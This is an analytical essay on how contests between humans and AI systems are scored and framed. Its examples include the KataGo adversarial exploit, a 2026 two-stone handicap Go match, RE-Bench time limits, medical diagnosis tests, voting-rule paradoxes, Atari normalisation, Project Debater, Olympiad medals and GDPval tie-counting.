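*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives one answer in its title. It is hard to call a player better than all humans if an amateur can beat it nine times out of ten. People also don't share KataGo's flaw. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo kept falling for versions of it after training on many examples. The attack uses legal moves on an ordinary board, so KataGo's supporters can't dismiss it as something other than Go.

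Others still use the word "superhuman" but qualify it. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Adam Gleave, who helped lead the attacks, said his team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". On this view, the exploit shows that average-case and worst-case strength can differ enormously, but KataGo's wins over people who play normally are still as impressive as before.

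One could also object that no human champion has faced a comparable test. The attackers had a frozen copy of their opponent, could examine its response to any position and used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. If someone could play thousands of games against a champion who forgot each one, they might find a reliable trick too. The objection has some merit for the trained adversaries, but less for Pelrine, who won by hand with a method that other people have since copied. Real champions also remember their defeats and adjust, so a program that stays the same between games is at a disadvantage when opponents can play it again.

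KataGo is stronger than any professional who plays ordinary Go against it, but not than every human who is free to prepare. It is still super-human in Hernández-Orallo's terms (better than most people), but Pelrine's results count against calling it strongly super-human (better than all people).

Before the exploit was found, many researchers had reason to expect a smaller gap. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, so cycles should matter little among the best players. The adversary does not fit this argument well, because it is a weak player that beats a very strong one. A tournament restricted to strong, conventional players would probably never have revealed the cycle.

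Some training methods are designed for the worst case. In two-player poker, developers can use counterfactual regret minimisation to approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, much like choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues suggest that related methods might make Go programs safer, though the basic version is hard to apply to games as large as Go.

### Choosing the humans and letting them prepare

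The choice of human players determines which kind of strength a contest measures. Champions are the hardest test of ordinary play, but there are few of them and their matches tend to be short, which leaves little time to experiment. They may also be reluctant to try bizarre moves in public with a title or reputation at stake.

Volunteers are more numerous and more varied than champions. Casual players can raise a machine's average, as they may have done in OpenAI's public games, but a volunteer who can return as often as they like has a better chance of finding a flaw than a champion with two games. Organisers who hire contractors can control who takes part and how long they practise. But a contractor on a flat fee has little reason to spend days looking for a weakness, so organisers who want a serious search would do better to pay a bonus for wins.

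Rest and preparation can change the result even when the players stay the same. After his loss to Deep Blue, Kasparov pointed out that he needed rest and the machine did not. He also argued that IBM should have let him see Deep Blue's earlier games. IBM's team had prepared openings specifically for him, although Canaan and colleagues note that none of them came up in the 1997 match. His complaint about unequal access was fair, but there is little evidence that this preparation decided the match.

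Access to a program's past games may not be enough to reveal its weaknesses. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practiced against it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before their attacks. Ordinary practice teaches people to play better Go, and the weakness lay in positions that good players seldom create. Once an adversary had found the method, Pelrine could learn it from the adversary's game records alone.

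Organisers can measure both kinds of strength by testing the same version of a machine against opponents who have never seen it and against opponents who have had time to attack it. KataGo would win nearly every game against unprepared professionals, while a KataGo bot won fewer than one in ten against Pelrine. Organisers should report the two results separately, because an average would not describe how the machine performs against either kind of opponent.

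## What does a win mean when the two sides played under different conditions?

A contest with KataGo can be closer if the opponent prepares for it or the organisers give the human a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two stones already on the board. He lost the first game and won the other two, and news outlets reported that he was the first human to win an official series against the program.

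The time rules also favoured Shin. Before the match, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) reported that he would have five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo would have 20 seconds a move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). The second game took 4 hours 50 minutes and 299 moves, so KataGo can have used at most about 50 minutes, and Shin must have used about four hours.

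KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards (김, 2026, *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*), which is modest hardware for a leading AI system. But it becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move, and 20 seconds on four such cards should allow thousands of visits. The time limit was probably a much smaller disadvantage for KataGo than the handicap stones.

### What two stones are worth

Go players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Moving first is an advantage, so in an even game the second player usually receives 6.5 or 7.5 points as compensation. In a two-stone game, the weaker player starts with two stones in place and the stronger player moves next. 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) values this head start at about 17 points, roughly two and a half times the usual compensation.

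Shin almost certainly led by 18.5 points at the start of the third game, as 凤凰网 reports, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. 김 instead says that KataGo received 18.5 points to make up for the handicap stones. In that case the two advantages would have roughly cancelled out, and Shin would have won a nearly even game by 11.5 points, though he had said before the match that winning an even game was impossible. The 99% estimate is also inconsistent with KataGo having been fully compensated.

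The starting lead makes it possible to see who played better after the game began.

| Game | Shin's estimated lead at the start | Result | Points KataGo gained during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | About 17 or 18 | Shin resigned | Probably more than the whole lead |
| 19 July | About 17 | Shin won by 4.5 | About 12.5 |
| 21 July | 18.5 | Shin won by 11.5 | About 7 |

KataGo gained points on Shin in every game, including the two it lost. Shin gave up some of them by choice, because a player who is ahead can afford to lose a few points to avoid a dangerous fight. He said afterwards that he had put aside his usual style to play defensively. The points KataGo gained may therefore exaggerate the difference in skill.

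The match may also have made Shin look stronger against KataGo than he is. He observed that KataGo doesn't gamble when it is behind. A human professional who gives a weaker player two stones will often set traps and start complicated fights, hoping for a mistake. KataGo chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, which rules out most such gambles, so it may be worse at giving handicaps than at ordinary Go.

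Similarly, the 99% estimate is roughly how often Black would win if both sides played on as well as KataGo. If Shin had really had a 99% chance of winning each game, he would have lost at least one of the three only 3% of the time.

A handicap match is a good way to measure the gap between two players, but not to find out which is stronger. Suppose a human would win 2% of even games against a machine, 15% with a one-stone handicap, 50% with two stones and 85% with three. Organisers who know this can arrange a crushing win for the machine, a close match or a comfortable win for the human by choosing the handicap. The gap is measured by the handicap at which each side wins half the games, which here is two stones.

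Three games at one handicap give only a rough estimate of the handicap that would make the two sides even. Shin won two of the three, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for his win rate with two stones. He had expected three stones to favour him and thought two were worth trying. However, KataGo had previously dominated professionals who took two stones, according to the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited by 凤凰网. Shin's result makes it more plausible that the best human is about two stones behind KataGo under these time limits, but the gap could easily be larger or somewhat smaller.

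### Reports that left out the stones

After the win on 19 July, IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game with a two-stone handicap. Each of those qualifications is needed because Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had used the ring attack to beat a KataGo bot years earlier on a public server, with no handicap.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves most of the match conditions out of its opening, which calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo and an encouraging sign of human abilities almost 30 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Neither the headline nor the opening mentions the handicap stones. The headline and summary of 이데일리's *신진서, 최강 AI 카타고 꺾었다…1패 뒤 2연승 ‘인간의 역전승’* (2026) present the match as the first official contest between a top human and an AI since Lee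 played AlphaGo, with the human as the final winner. Because Lee had played on even terms, a reader could conclude that people had since caught up with machines, though Shin himself thought the opposite.

A report can mention the handicap and still reverse its meaning with one word. 천 (2026) wrote in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin had won *although* it was a two-stone game. In the summary of 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), he won *even* under two-stone conditions, as though the stones had hindered rather than helped him.

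Leaving out the handicap makes the human look stronger relative to the machine, whoever wins. After Shin lost the first game, the headline and summary of *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reported another failure to overcome AI without mentioning that he had started about 17 points ahead. Readers unaware of the head start would have underestimated the machine after that loss, and also after his two wins.

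### Seven kinds of inequality

Organisers choose a handicap and can count it, but most differences between people and machines are harder to see. Canaan and colleagues start from the common view that a contest is unfair if one side benefits substantially from circumstances that shouldn't affect the game. Which circumstances those are depends on the game. Chess would be unfair if physically stronger people started with more pieces, but nobody complains that weightlifting favours strong people.

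They list seven dimensions on which a human and a machine can differ. The last column of the table applies these to the match in Seoul.

| Dimension | What it compares | Shin against KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The information each side gets, and its form | Nearly equal, since both knew the whole position |
| Output | Possible actions, and the speed and precision of carrying them out | Nearly equal, with a professional placing KataGo's stones |
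| Experience | Time spent playing this game and similar ones | KataGo had played far more games |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have worked out, such as opening books | Korean professionals train with KataGo, so Shin could study his opponent |
| Compute | Processing power, energy or cost | Four graphics cards and 20 seconds a move, against one brain and five hours |
| Psychological | The effects of fear, fatigue and mood | Only Shin could tire or lose heart |
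| Common sense | General knowledge that helps in the game | Little effect in Go |

Input and output matter much more in video games. AlphaStar could at first see the whole map at once, and OpenAI Five could read the health of every visible unit without clicking on it. People, though, usually have the advantage of common sense in these games. Someone new to a game can guess that coins are worth collecting and dragons are dangerous, whereas a program may have to learn both by trial and error.

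People also judge these differences by a double standard. Human sports have explicit rules about input and output, such as weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but treat other differences as part of a competitor's skill. Spectators admire a chess player who calculates further ahead or stays calmer under pressure, but some of them call the match unfair when a machine has the same advantages.

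Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a human and a machine can be completely fair. Giving the human more help could make it fairer. Deep Blue had tables of openings and endgames, so perhaps Kasparov should have had them too. Deep Blue also tried out moves before choosing one, so perhaps he should have had a spare board to do the same. But this help has no obvious limit, and if the human may also use a chess program, the same algorithm could end up choosing the moves for both sides.

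The alternative is to take advantages away from the machine. But a critic can describe any of its methods as mere calculation, and banning all of them would leave no program to test. Programmers could imitate human nerves by adding random errors in tense positions, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. The paper concludes that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially equivalent to a human, with a human body and history.

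This is a strong argument against inferring human-level intelligence from a win at a game, as the paper says, but it is much weaker against narrower claims. An airline that wants the best crew schedules would count a program's freedom from fatigue as a real advantage, since the program would still have it at work. A psychologist comparing how people and programs plan would try to remove the effect of fatigue. The airline and the psychologist need different contests, and neither has to equalise all seven dimensions.

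The paper accepts that unequal contests have value, noting that after a landmark result, researchers often go on to reduce the machine's reliance on human expertise or very fast reactions. An unequal contest can therefore answer a question as long as the organisers state the conditions and the verdict applies only to those conditions. For example, "Shin won two games out of three with two stones, five hours and an opponent limited to 20 seconds a move" is true and informative, though unlikely to be used as a headline.

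### Bridge without the bidding

Organisers can also give both sides identical conditions by cutting out part of the game. In March 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, beat eight world champions at bridge in Paris. In bridge, a card game for two pairs of partners, the pairs first bid to decide how many rounds, called tricks, one pair must win. A member of that pair, the declarer, then plays both partners' cards against the two defenders.

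The Paris contest left out the bidding, and both the champions and NooK played only as declarer. The Guardian reported that the humans played 80 sets of ten deals. NooK played the same deals against the same opponents, which were other bridge programs, and did better in 67 of the sets. Two equal sides would each win about 40 sets, and 67 is six standard errors above that, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

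In some ways this bridge contest was a better experiment than the matches in poker or Go. Everyone had the same cards and faced the same defenders, so neither good hands nor weak opponents could favour one side. But the contest left out much of what makes bridge difficult. Partners use their bids to tell each other about their hands, and defenders do the same with the cards they play. A declarer controls both hands, so has no partner to understand or mislead.

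NooK and the eight bridge champions played against the same programs, but that didn't make the programs neutral opponents. The programs defended less well than expert humans, so a line of play that worked against them might fail against a champion. Experts who are good at reading people also couldn't use that skill against programs. NooK was clearly better than these champions at playing hands against these programs, but that doesn't establish that it was better at bridge as a whole.

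### The leader changes with the clock

In Seoul the two sides had different time limits. The length of a time limit can also decide the winner when both sides get the same one, because people and machines use extra time differently. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, showed this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that included making a program run as fast as possible. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The AI competitors were agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps.

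| Total time per task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as much as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as much as the best agents |

An organiser could have announced that machines were far better at AI research by choosing only the first row, or the opposite by choosing only the last. The agents wrote and tested code much faster than people, but gained less from additional hours. A person may spend much of the first two hours reading the instructions and planning, and benefit from that work only later.

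The large ratio in the first row is also partly due to the scale. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and 1 meant matching a strong reference solution. If the experts had scored 0.1 after two hours and the agents 0.4, the agents' score would have been four times as high but still less than halfway to the reference solution.

To reach a total of 32 hours, METR combined several eight-hour human attempts and took the best result, while an agent could divide its hours into many shorter attempts. In the eight hours a person spends on one attempt, an agent could make sixteen half-hour attempts. Counting only the best result rewards inconsistency. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of four attempts is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the typical attempt, and the best of sixteen is 1.8 above. This scoring is reasonable when anyone can easily check the results, as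 with code that either runs faster or doesn't, but not when failed attempts do harm, as in surgery.

Equal time also does not mean equal cost. An eight-hour agent run cost about $123, while METR paid its experts about $1,855 on average, so one human attempt cost about as much as 15 agent runs. These figures describe models from 2024. Later models are much stronger, so the point at which the experts overtook the agents is out of date.

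### A curve instead of a winner

A study can report each side's score at several time limits instead of choosing one. In the invented example below, the human gains 15 points each time the hours double and the machine gains 5. The machine costs an eighth as much per hour, so the last column gives it eight times as many hours as the human.

| Human's hours | Human's score | Machine's score, same hours | Machine's score, same money |
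|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| 8 | 75 | 65 | 80 |
| 16 | 90 | 70 | 85 |

The human catches up after four hours if both sides get equal time, and after about eleven if they get equal money. Neither result is more correct than the other. A team with a deadline tomorrow would use the equal-time comparison, while a team with a fixed budget would use the equal-money one. The same experiment can provide both if the organisers record scores throughout instead of only announcing who was ahead at the end.

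METR's later work went further and stopped comparing totals. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks of very different lengths and then recorded how often AI models completed the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The fitted curve has the form

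P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 0.86 would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

The best model in the 2025 paper had a horizon of about 50 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only about a fifth of that at 80%. Newer models have much longer horizons. Someone who can discard failures might care about the 50% figure, but someone who needs reliable work would want the 80% figure or an even stricter one.

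The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. In one comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who normally maintained it. If that ratio held in general, the same model with a one-hour horizon could replace an hour of a newcomer's work but only about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's.

### Doctors without their books

Tools can matter as much as time. In 2025, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested AI systems and physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a method described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Each participant began with a short description of a patient and could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. The researchers added up the estimated price of the tests and consultations.

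In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, a language model plays several cooperating doctors. The table compares MAI-DxO with the physicians and with its underlying model, OpenAI's o3, used alone.

| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| MAI-DxO, standard version | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 on its own | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

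The cost column makes the table more useful than a ranking by accuracy. The standard version of MAI-DxO was both cheaper and more accurate than o3 alone, so on these measures there was no reason to prefer o3. Choosing between the two versions of MAI-DxO is harder, because the more accurate one costs about $4,800 more per case and gets 5 or 6 more cases right in every hundred, or more than $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

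The comparison with physicians is much less informative about medical practice. The 21 physicians were generalists, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. At work they could have looked up an unusual symptom, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. The result is good evidence that MAI-DxO diagnosed these cases better than generalists working from memory, but not that it was four times as good as doctors working normally.

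The ban had a reasonable purpose, since the journal had already published the cases and a physician with a search engine might have found the answer without making a diagnosis. Reference books alone probably wouldn't have closed a gap of 60 percentage points on cases this rare, but the study didn't test that. Researchers could test it on unpublished cases by adding one group of physicians with their usual resources and another group who can also use the AI system.

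## How do points, medals and votes turn one performance into different winners?

Even if the physicians and the AI system had worked under identical conditions, people could still disagree about who did better, because someone has to combine many results into one, and the method they choose can determine who wins. Suppose a machine and a human attempt the same three tasks under the same conditions, with each task marked out of 100.

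| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Median | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 60 | 58 | **71** | 60 | 1 |
| Human | 70 | 65 | 63 | 66 | **65** | **2** |

The machine wins by mean because its 25-point lead on task 1 outweighs its two 5-point deficits. The median is the middle score, so the machine's median would still be 60 if it had scored 61 on task 1 instead of 95. The number of tasks won also doesn't depend on the size of each lead. A pass mark can favour either side. With a pass mark of 60, the human passes three tasks and the machine two, but with a pass mark of 80, the machine passes one and the human none.

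The mean makes sense when points are interchangeable, as money is. A trader who makes $95,000, $60,000 and $58,000 in three months is better off than one who makes $70,000, $65,000 and $63,000. A hospital that needs an interpreter for three languages would care more about a pass mark in each, because excellent Spanish doesn't help a patient who speaks only Polish. Organisers face a similar choice when they combine results from several people instead of several tasks.

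The choice of tasks also affects who wins. If the organisers split task 1 into three similar tasks, and each side repeats its task 1 score on all three, the machine wins by every measure in the table. Its median rises to 95, against the human's 70, and it wins three of the five tasks.

### When each task has a vote

Counting tasks won is like holding an election in which each task is one vote for whoever did best on it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea by treating each task as a ranking of all the contestants and combining the rankings with a voting rule. This avoids having to decide how many seconds in a bicycle race are worth one basket in basketball, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

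With two contestants, a majority of tasks gives a clear winner unless they tie. With three, it may not.

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine | Ana | Ben |
| 2 | Ana | Ben | Machine |
| 3 | Ben | Machine | Ana |

The machine beats Ana on tasks 1 and 3, Ana beats Ben on tasks 1 and 2, and Ben beats the machine on tasks 2 and 3. Whoever the organisers choose, another contestant did better on two tasks out of three. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Cycles in Go arise because one player's style happens to defeat another's, but these contestants never play each other, so their cycle comes entirely from how the results are counted.

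Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same pattern in published test results for language models. They compared three models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined, but they searched many combinations to find them, so this doesn't mean that most comparisons contain one.

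Organisers can avoid cycles by averaging each contestant's rank, but then an extra entrant can change the order of the others. In the history results, Claude-3-Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Because Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, it pushed Claude-3-Opus down a place for speed and left GPT-3.5's place unchanged. GPT-3.5 then moved ahead overall, although neither model's answers had changed. Adding a model could cause a reversal like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

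The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such trouble is unavoidable. With three or more contestants, no rule for combining every possible set of rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It always produces a consistent order.
- If every task puts X above Y, so does the final order.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- No single task always decides the result.

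The theorem doesn't apply to averaged scores, because a new entrant doesn't change anyone else's mean. But someone has to choose a common scale for the scores. If task 1 in the first example carried a third as many marks as each of the others, the human would win by mean too. No rule is neutral, because each one either ignores the size of a lead or depends on somebody's judgement of how much that lead should count.

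Arrow's theorem doesn't make every ranking arbitrary, because it applies to rules that must handle any possible set of rankings, and real rankings often follow a pattern. Suppose models can be lined up from small and fast to large and accurate, and each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its top-ranked point on that line. Majority voting then cannot produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested.

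### First and seventh at the same games

Atari video games became a standard test of AI in the 2010s. Lanctot and colleagues used published scores on 54 games to rank eight game-playing programs, a human, and a player that pressed buttons at random. DeepMind's Rainbow was the best program overall.

| Rule | Human's result | Rainbow's result | Human's place out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 19 | 11 | 1st |
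| Finishes in the top three | 23 | 38 | 3rd |
| One point for each rival beaten in each game | 264 | 384 | 6th |
| Rivals beaten on a majority of games | 3 | 9 | 7th |

The human was the best player of some games and did badly at many others. Counting games won ignores the bad results, while the last two rules penalise them.

The human also benefited from facing several similar programs. Seven of the eight were versions of the same design, called DQN, and they took first places from one another, so the human could come first by winning only 35% of the games. Rainbow took fewer first places but beat the human on a majority of games when the two were compared directly. In *Jeopardy!*, by contrast, the two humans competed with each other for clues.

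In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) propose Nash averaging, a method to stop duplicate tasks or contestants from affecting the result. In the version for tasks, one imaginary player chooses a mixture of contestants to maximize the score, and an opponent weights the tasks to minimize it.

In the three-task example, after rescaling each task so that the best score is 1 and the worst is 0, the machine has 1, 0 and 0, and the human has 0, 1 and 1. The opponent does best by giving half the weight to task 1 and a quarter to each of the others, so both sides average 0.5 and tie. Tasks 2 and 3 gave identical results after rescaling, so they share the weight that either would have received alone. Splitting task 1 into three similar tasks would no longer help the machine, because the new tasks would share task 1's half of the weight.

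The method ranked 20 Atari players, including a human, and put the human in a tie for first. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had looked better than people because the collection had too many games that suited programs and too few that tested distinctively human skills.

The tie is less impressive than it sounds because the method gives every contestant in the best mixture the same score, which makes ties at the top common. When Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to their own ten players, it gave no weight to 50 of the 54 games and 40% of the weight to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of exploration. The human tied with three programs. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harsh and that users may have good reason to disagree with its weights. Their result is good evidence that the programs had serious weaknesses, but not that humans and programs were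 equally good at Atari games overall.

One way to choose among scoring rules is to test how well their rankings predict the results of other games. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human *Diplomacy* players using about 28,000 games and checked how well each ranking predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others. Counting the rivals that each player usually beat predicted better than Elo ratings, while awarding a point for each rival beaten in each game predicted worse. Lanctot and Berthet (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, then searched directly for the ranking that makes the fewest mistakes about who finishes ahead of whom. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used the same method, treating each of up to 360 games as a voter.

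A good prediction rule assumes that there is one true order to discover. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) questions this assumption for chatbots, because users who want warmth and users who want brevity may never agree on which chatbot is best. In that case, a single ranking will misrepresent some users' preferences, no matter how many votes it uses.

### A few enormous scores

Atari games have very different scales, so researchers usually converted each program's score into a percentage of a human's:

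100 × (program − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. The random player gets 0% and the human gets 100%. DeepMind popularised this measure in 2015 with DQN, which scored more than 2,500% on *Video Pinball* and 0% on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Such a range can inflate the average. A hypothetical program that scores 2,500%, 120%, 80%, 60% and 0% on five games has a mean of 552%, which sounds like overwhelming superiority, but its median is 80% and it beats the human on only two games. Capping each score at 100% before averaging lowers the mean to 68%.

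A weak human score can also produce very large percentages. Suppose random play earns 10 points, the human earns 12 and the program earns 60. The program has five times as many points as the human, but its normalised score is (60 − 10)/(12 − 10), or 2,500%. If the human had earned 35 points, the program's 60 points would have given a normalised score of 200%.

The human in DeepMind's comparison was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, enough to learn the rules of most Atari games but not to master them. Later researchers replaced the tester's score with the human world record. If the record in the last example were 510 points, the program's 2,500% would become 10%. Rainbow outscored the tester on the typical game, but on average it got less than a quarter of the way from random play to the world record.

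The median can also mislead. A program that beat the tester at 29 of 57 games would have a median above 100% even if it failed completely at the other 28. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester at all 57 games in the usual set, so it wins by mean, median or any other rule that compares it with the tester. This does not show that it could beat an expert.

### The debate that both sides won

On 11 February 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a program that argues aloud in English, debated Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world debating championships. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Natarajan argued against. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the winner was the side that gained more support.

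Before the debate, 79% of voters supported subsidies, 13% opposed them and 8% were undecided, according to Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019). Afterwards, support had fallen to 62%, and Synced (2019) reports that opposition had risen to 30%. The audience also said which speaker had better enriched their knowledge.

| Question | Project Debater | Natarajan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
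| Whose side gained support? | −17 points | +17 points | Natarajan |
| Whose side had more support at the end? | 62% | 30% | Project Debater |
| Who taught the audience more? | Almost 60% | 20% | Project Debater |

VentureBeat (2019) gave a third verdict, calling the vote a draw and saying that 17% had changed their minds on each side. But equal numbers moving in both directions would have left the totals unchanged.

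Measuring the change in opinion is better than counting the final vote, which the machine would probably have won without a debate. In the Scientific American podcast *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, IBM's Noam Slonim called the rule a reasonable measure, but it favours whoever starts with the less popular side. Natarajan had 79% of the audience to convert, while Project Debater had only 13%. If each speaker had won over 26% of the other's original supporters, Project Debater would have lost about 20 points and gained about 3, a net loss that matches the published result almost exactly.

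The totals are therefore consistent with two equally persuasive speakers, but also with Natarajan converting 17% of the audience and Project Debater converting nobody. Government Technology reports that 416 people voted both times, so IBM could have distinguished between these possibilities by publishing how many switched in each direction. A second debate before a new audience, with the speakers' sides swapped, would have balanced the advantage, much as duplicate poker balances the advantage of good cards.

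The question about knowledge has a different bias, which favors the program. A system that can search hundreds of millions of articles will tend to produce more facts than a person with 15 minutes to prepare, and an audience can learn many facts from a speaker without being convinced. Slonim said that Project Debater scored higher on this question in almost all its debates with people. But he judged it somewhat inferior to expert debaters on average when IBM tested it on 80 topics. That broader test supports Natarajan's win better than the vote on preschools does.

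### What a gold medal leaves out

A medal replaces a score with a category. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The cut-off for gold that year was 35.

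Headlines about AI winning gold were accurate, but they could suggest that the systems came first. About a twelfth of Olympiad contestants win gold, so dozens of the world's strongest young mathematicians matched or beat the systems, and the best students outscored them with full marks.

The cut-off exaggerates some differences and hides others. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28, one point below the gold cut-off, so they reached only silver standard. One more point would have changed the medal, while seven more points in 2025 would have made no difference to it. The cut-off also moves from year to year with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the field, so the same score can earn different medals.

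In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI system to get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Chen. The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad reports that Huawei's model also got full marks. Estado de Minas announced in its headline, *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026), that AI had caught up with humans. The best machines' medal results were the same as in 2025, but no student could now outscore them.

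A perfect score shows that a system did at least as well as everyone else on the six problems, but not how much harder the problems could have been before it failed. If a student and a machine both score the full 42 points, they tie even if one could have solved twice as many problems in the same time.

### Ties, near misses and the professional's work

Tests of paid work often compare a machine's product with a professional's and report how often the machine did well enough. The result then depends on how the test scores ties and cases where the machine's product is slightly worse.

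OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare the machine's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or that neither is better. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, calls the 70.9% that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved in December 2025 a "win rate", but the figure counts ties as well as wins. So the model lost 29.1% of comparisons, but how often it won depends on the number of ties. The table gives three possibilities.

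| Ties | Machine wins | Professional wins | Machine's wins plus ties | Machine's score if a tie is worth half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.9% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 50.9% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.9% |
| 41.8% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 50% |

In the last row the two sides are exactly equal, and the professionals could claim a score of 70.9% too. When a share t of comparisons are ties, two equal sides each have wins plus ties of

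(1 + t) / 2,

so 50% is the mark of equality only if there are no ties. With 30% ties, it is 65%. GPT-5.2 probably did win more often than it lost, since the alternative requires ties in more than two comparisons out of five. But a model that scored 55% by this measure could easily have lost more often than it won. Giving each side half a point for a tie, as chess does, would put equality back at 50%.

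The Remote Labor Index uses larger pieces of work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that its 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the machine's version of each project with one that a paid professional made. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the headline figure, the automation rate, as the share of projects on which the machine's work is at least as good as the professional's.

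The best system scored 2.5% on the *Remote Labor Index* when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score had risen to 16.1%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both count a tie as a success for the machine, so the treatment of ties cannot explain why GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval when the best systems scored only a few per cent on the Remote Labor Index. A more likely reason is that the Remote Labor Index uses longer and more varied projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that a machine could take over a whole job.

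Both tests also count a near miss as a complete failure. An animation that a client would reject because of one faulty scene scores the same as a blank file. This is reasonable for a client who needs finished work, but it can make progress look sudden. If a system falls slightly short on 30 projects out of 100, a small improvement on all 30 could raise its automation rate by 30 percentage points. Its earlier low scores would have made it look further from professional standard than it was.

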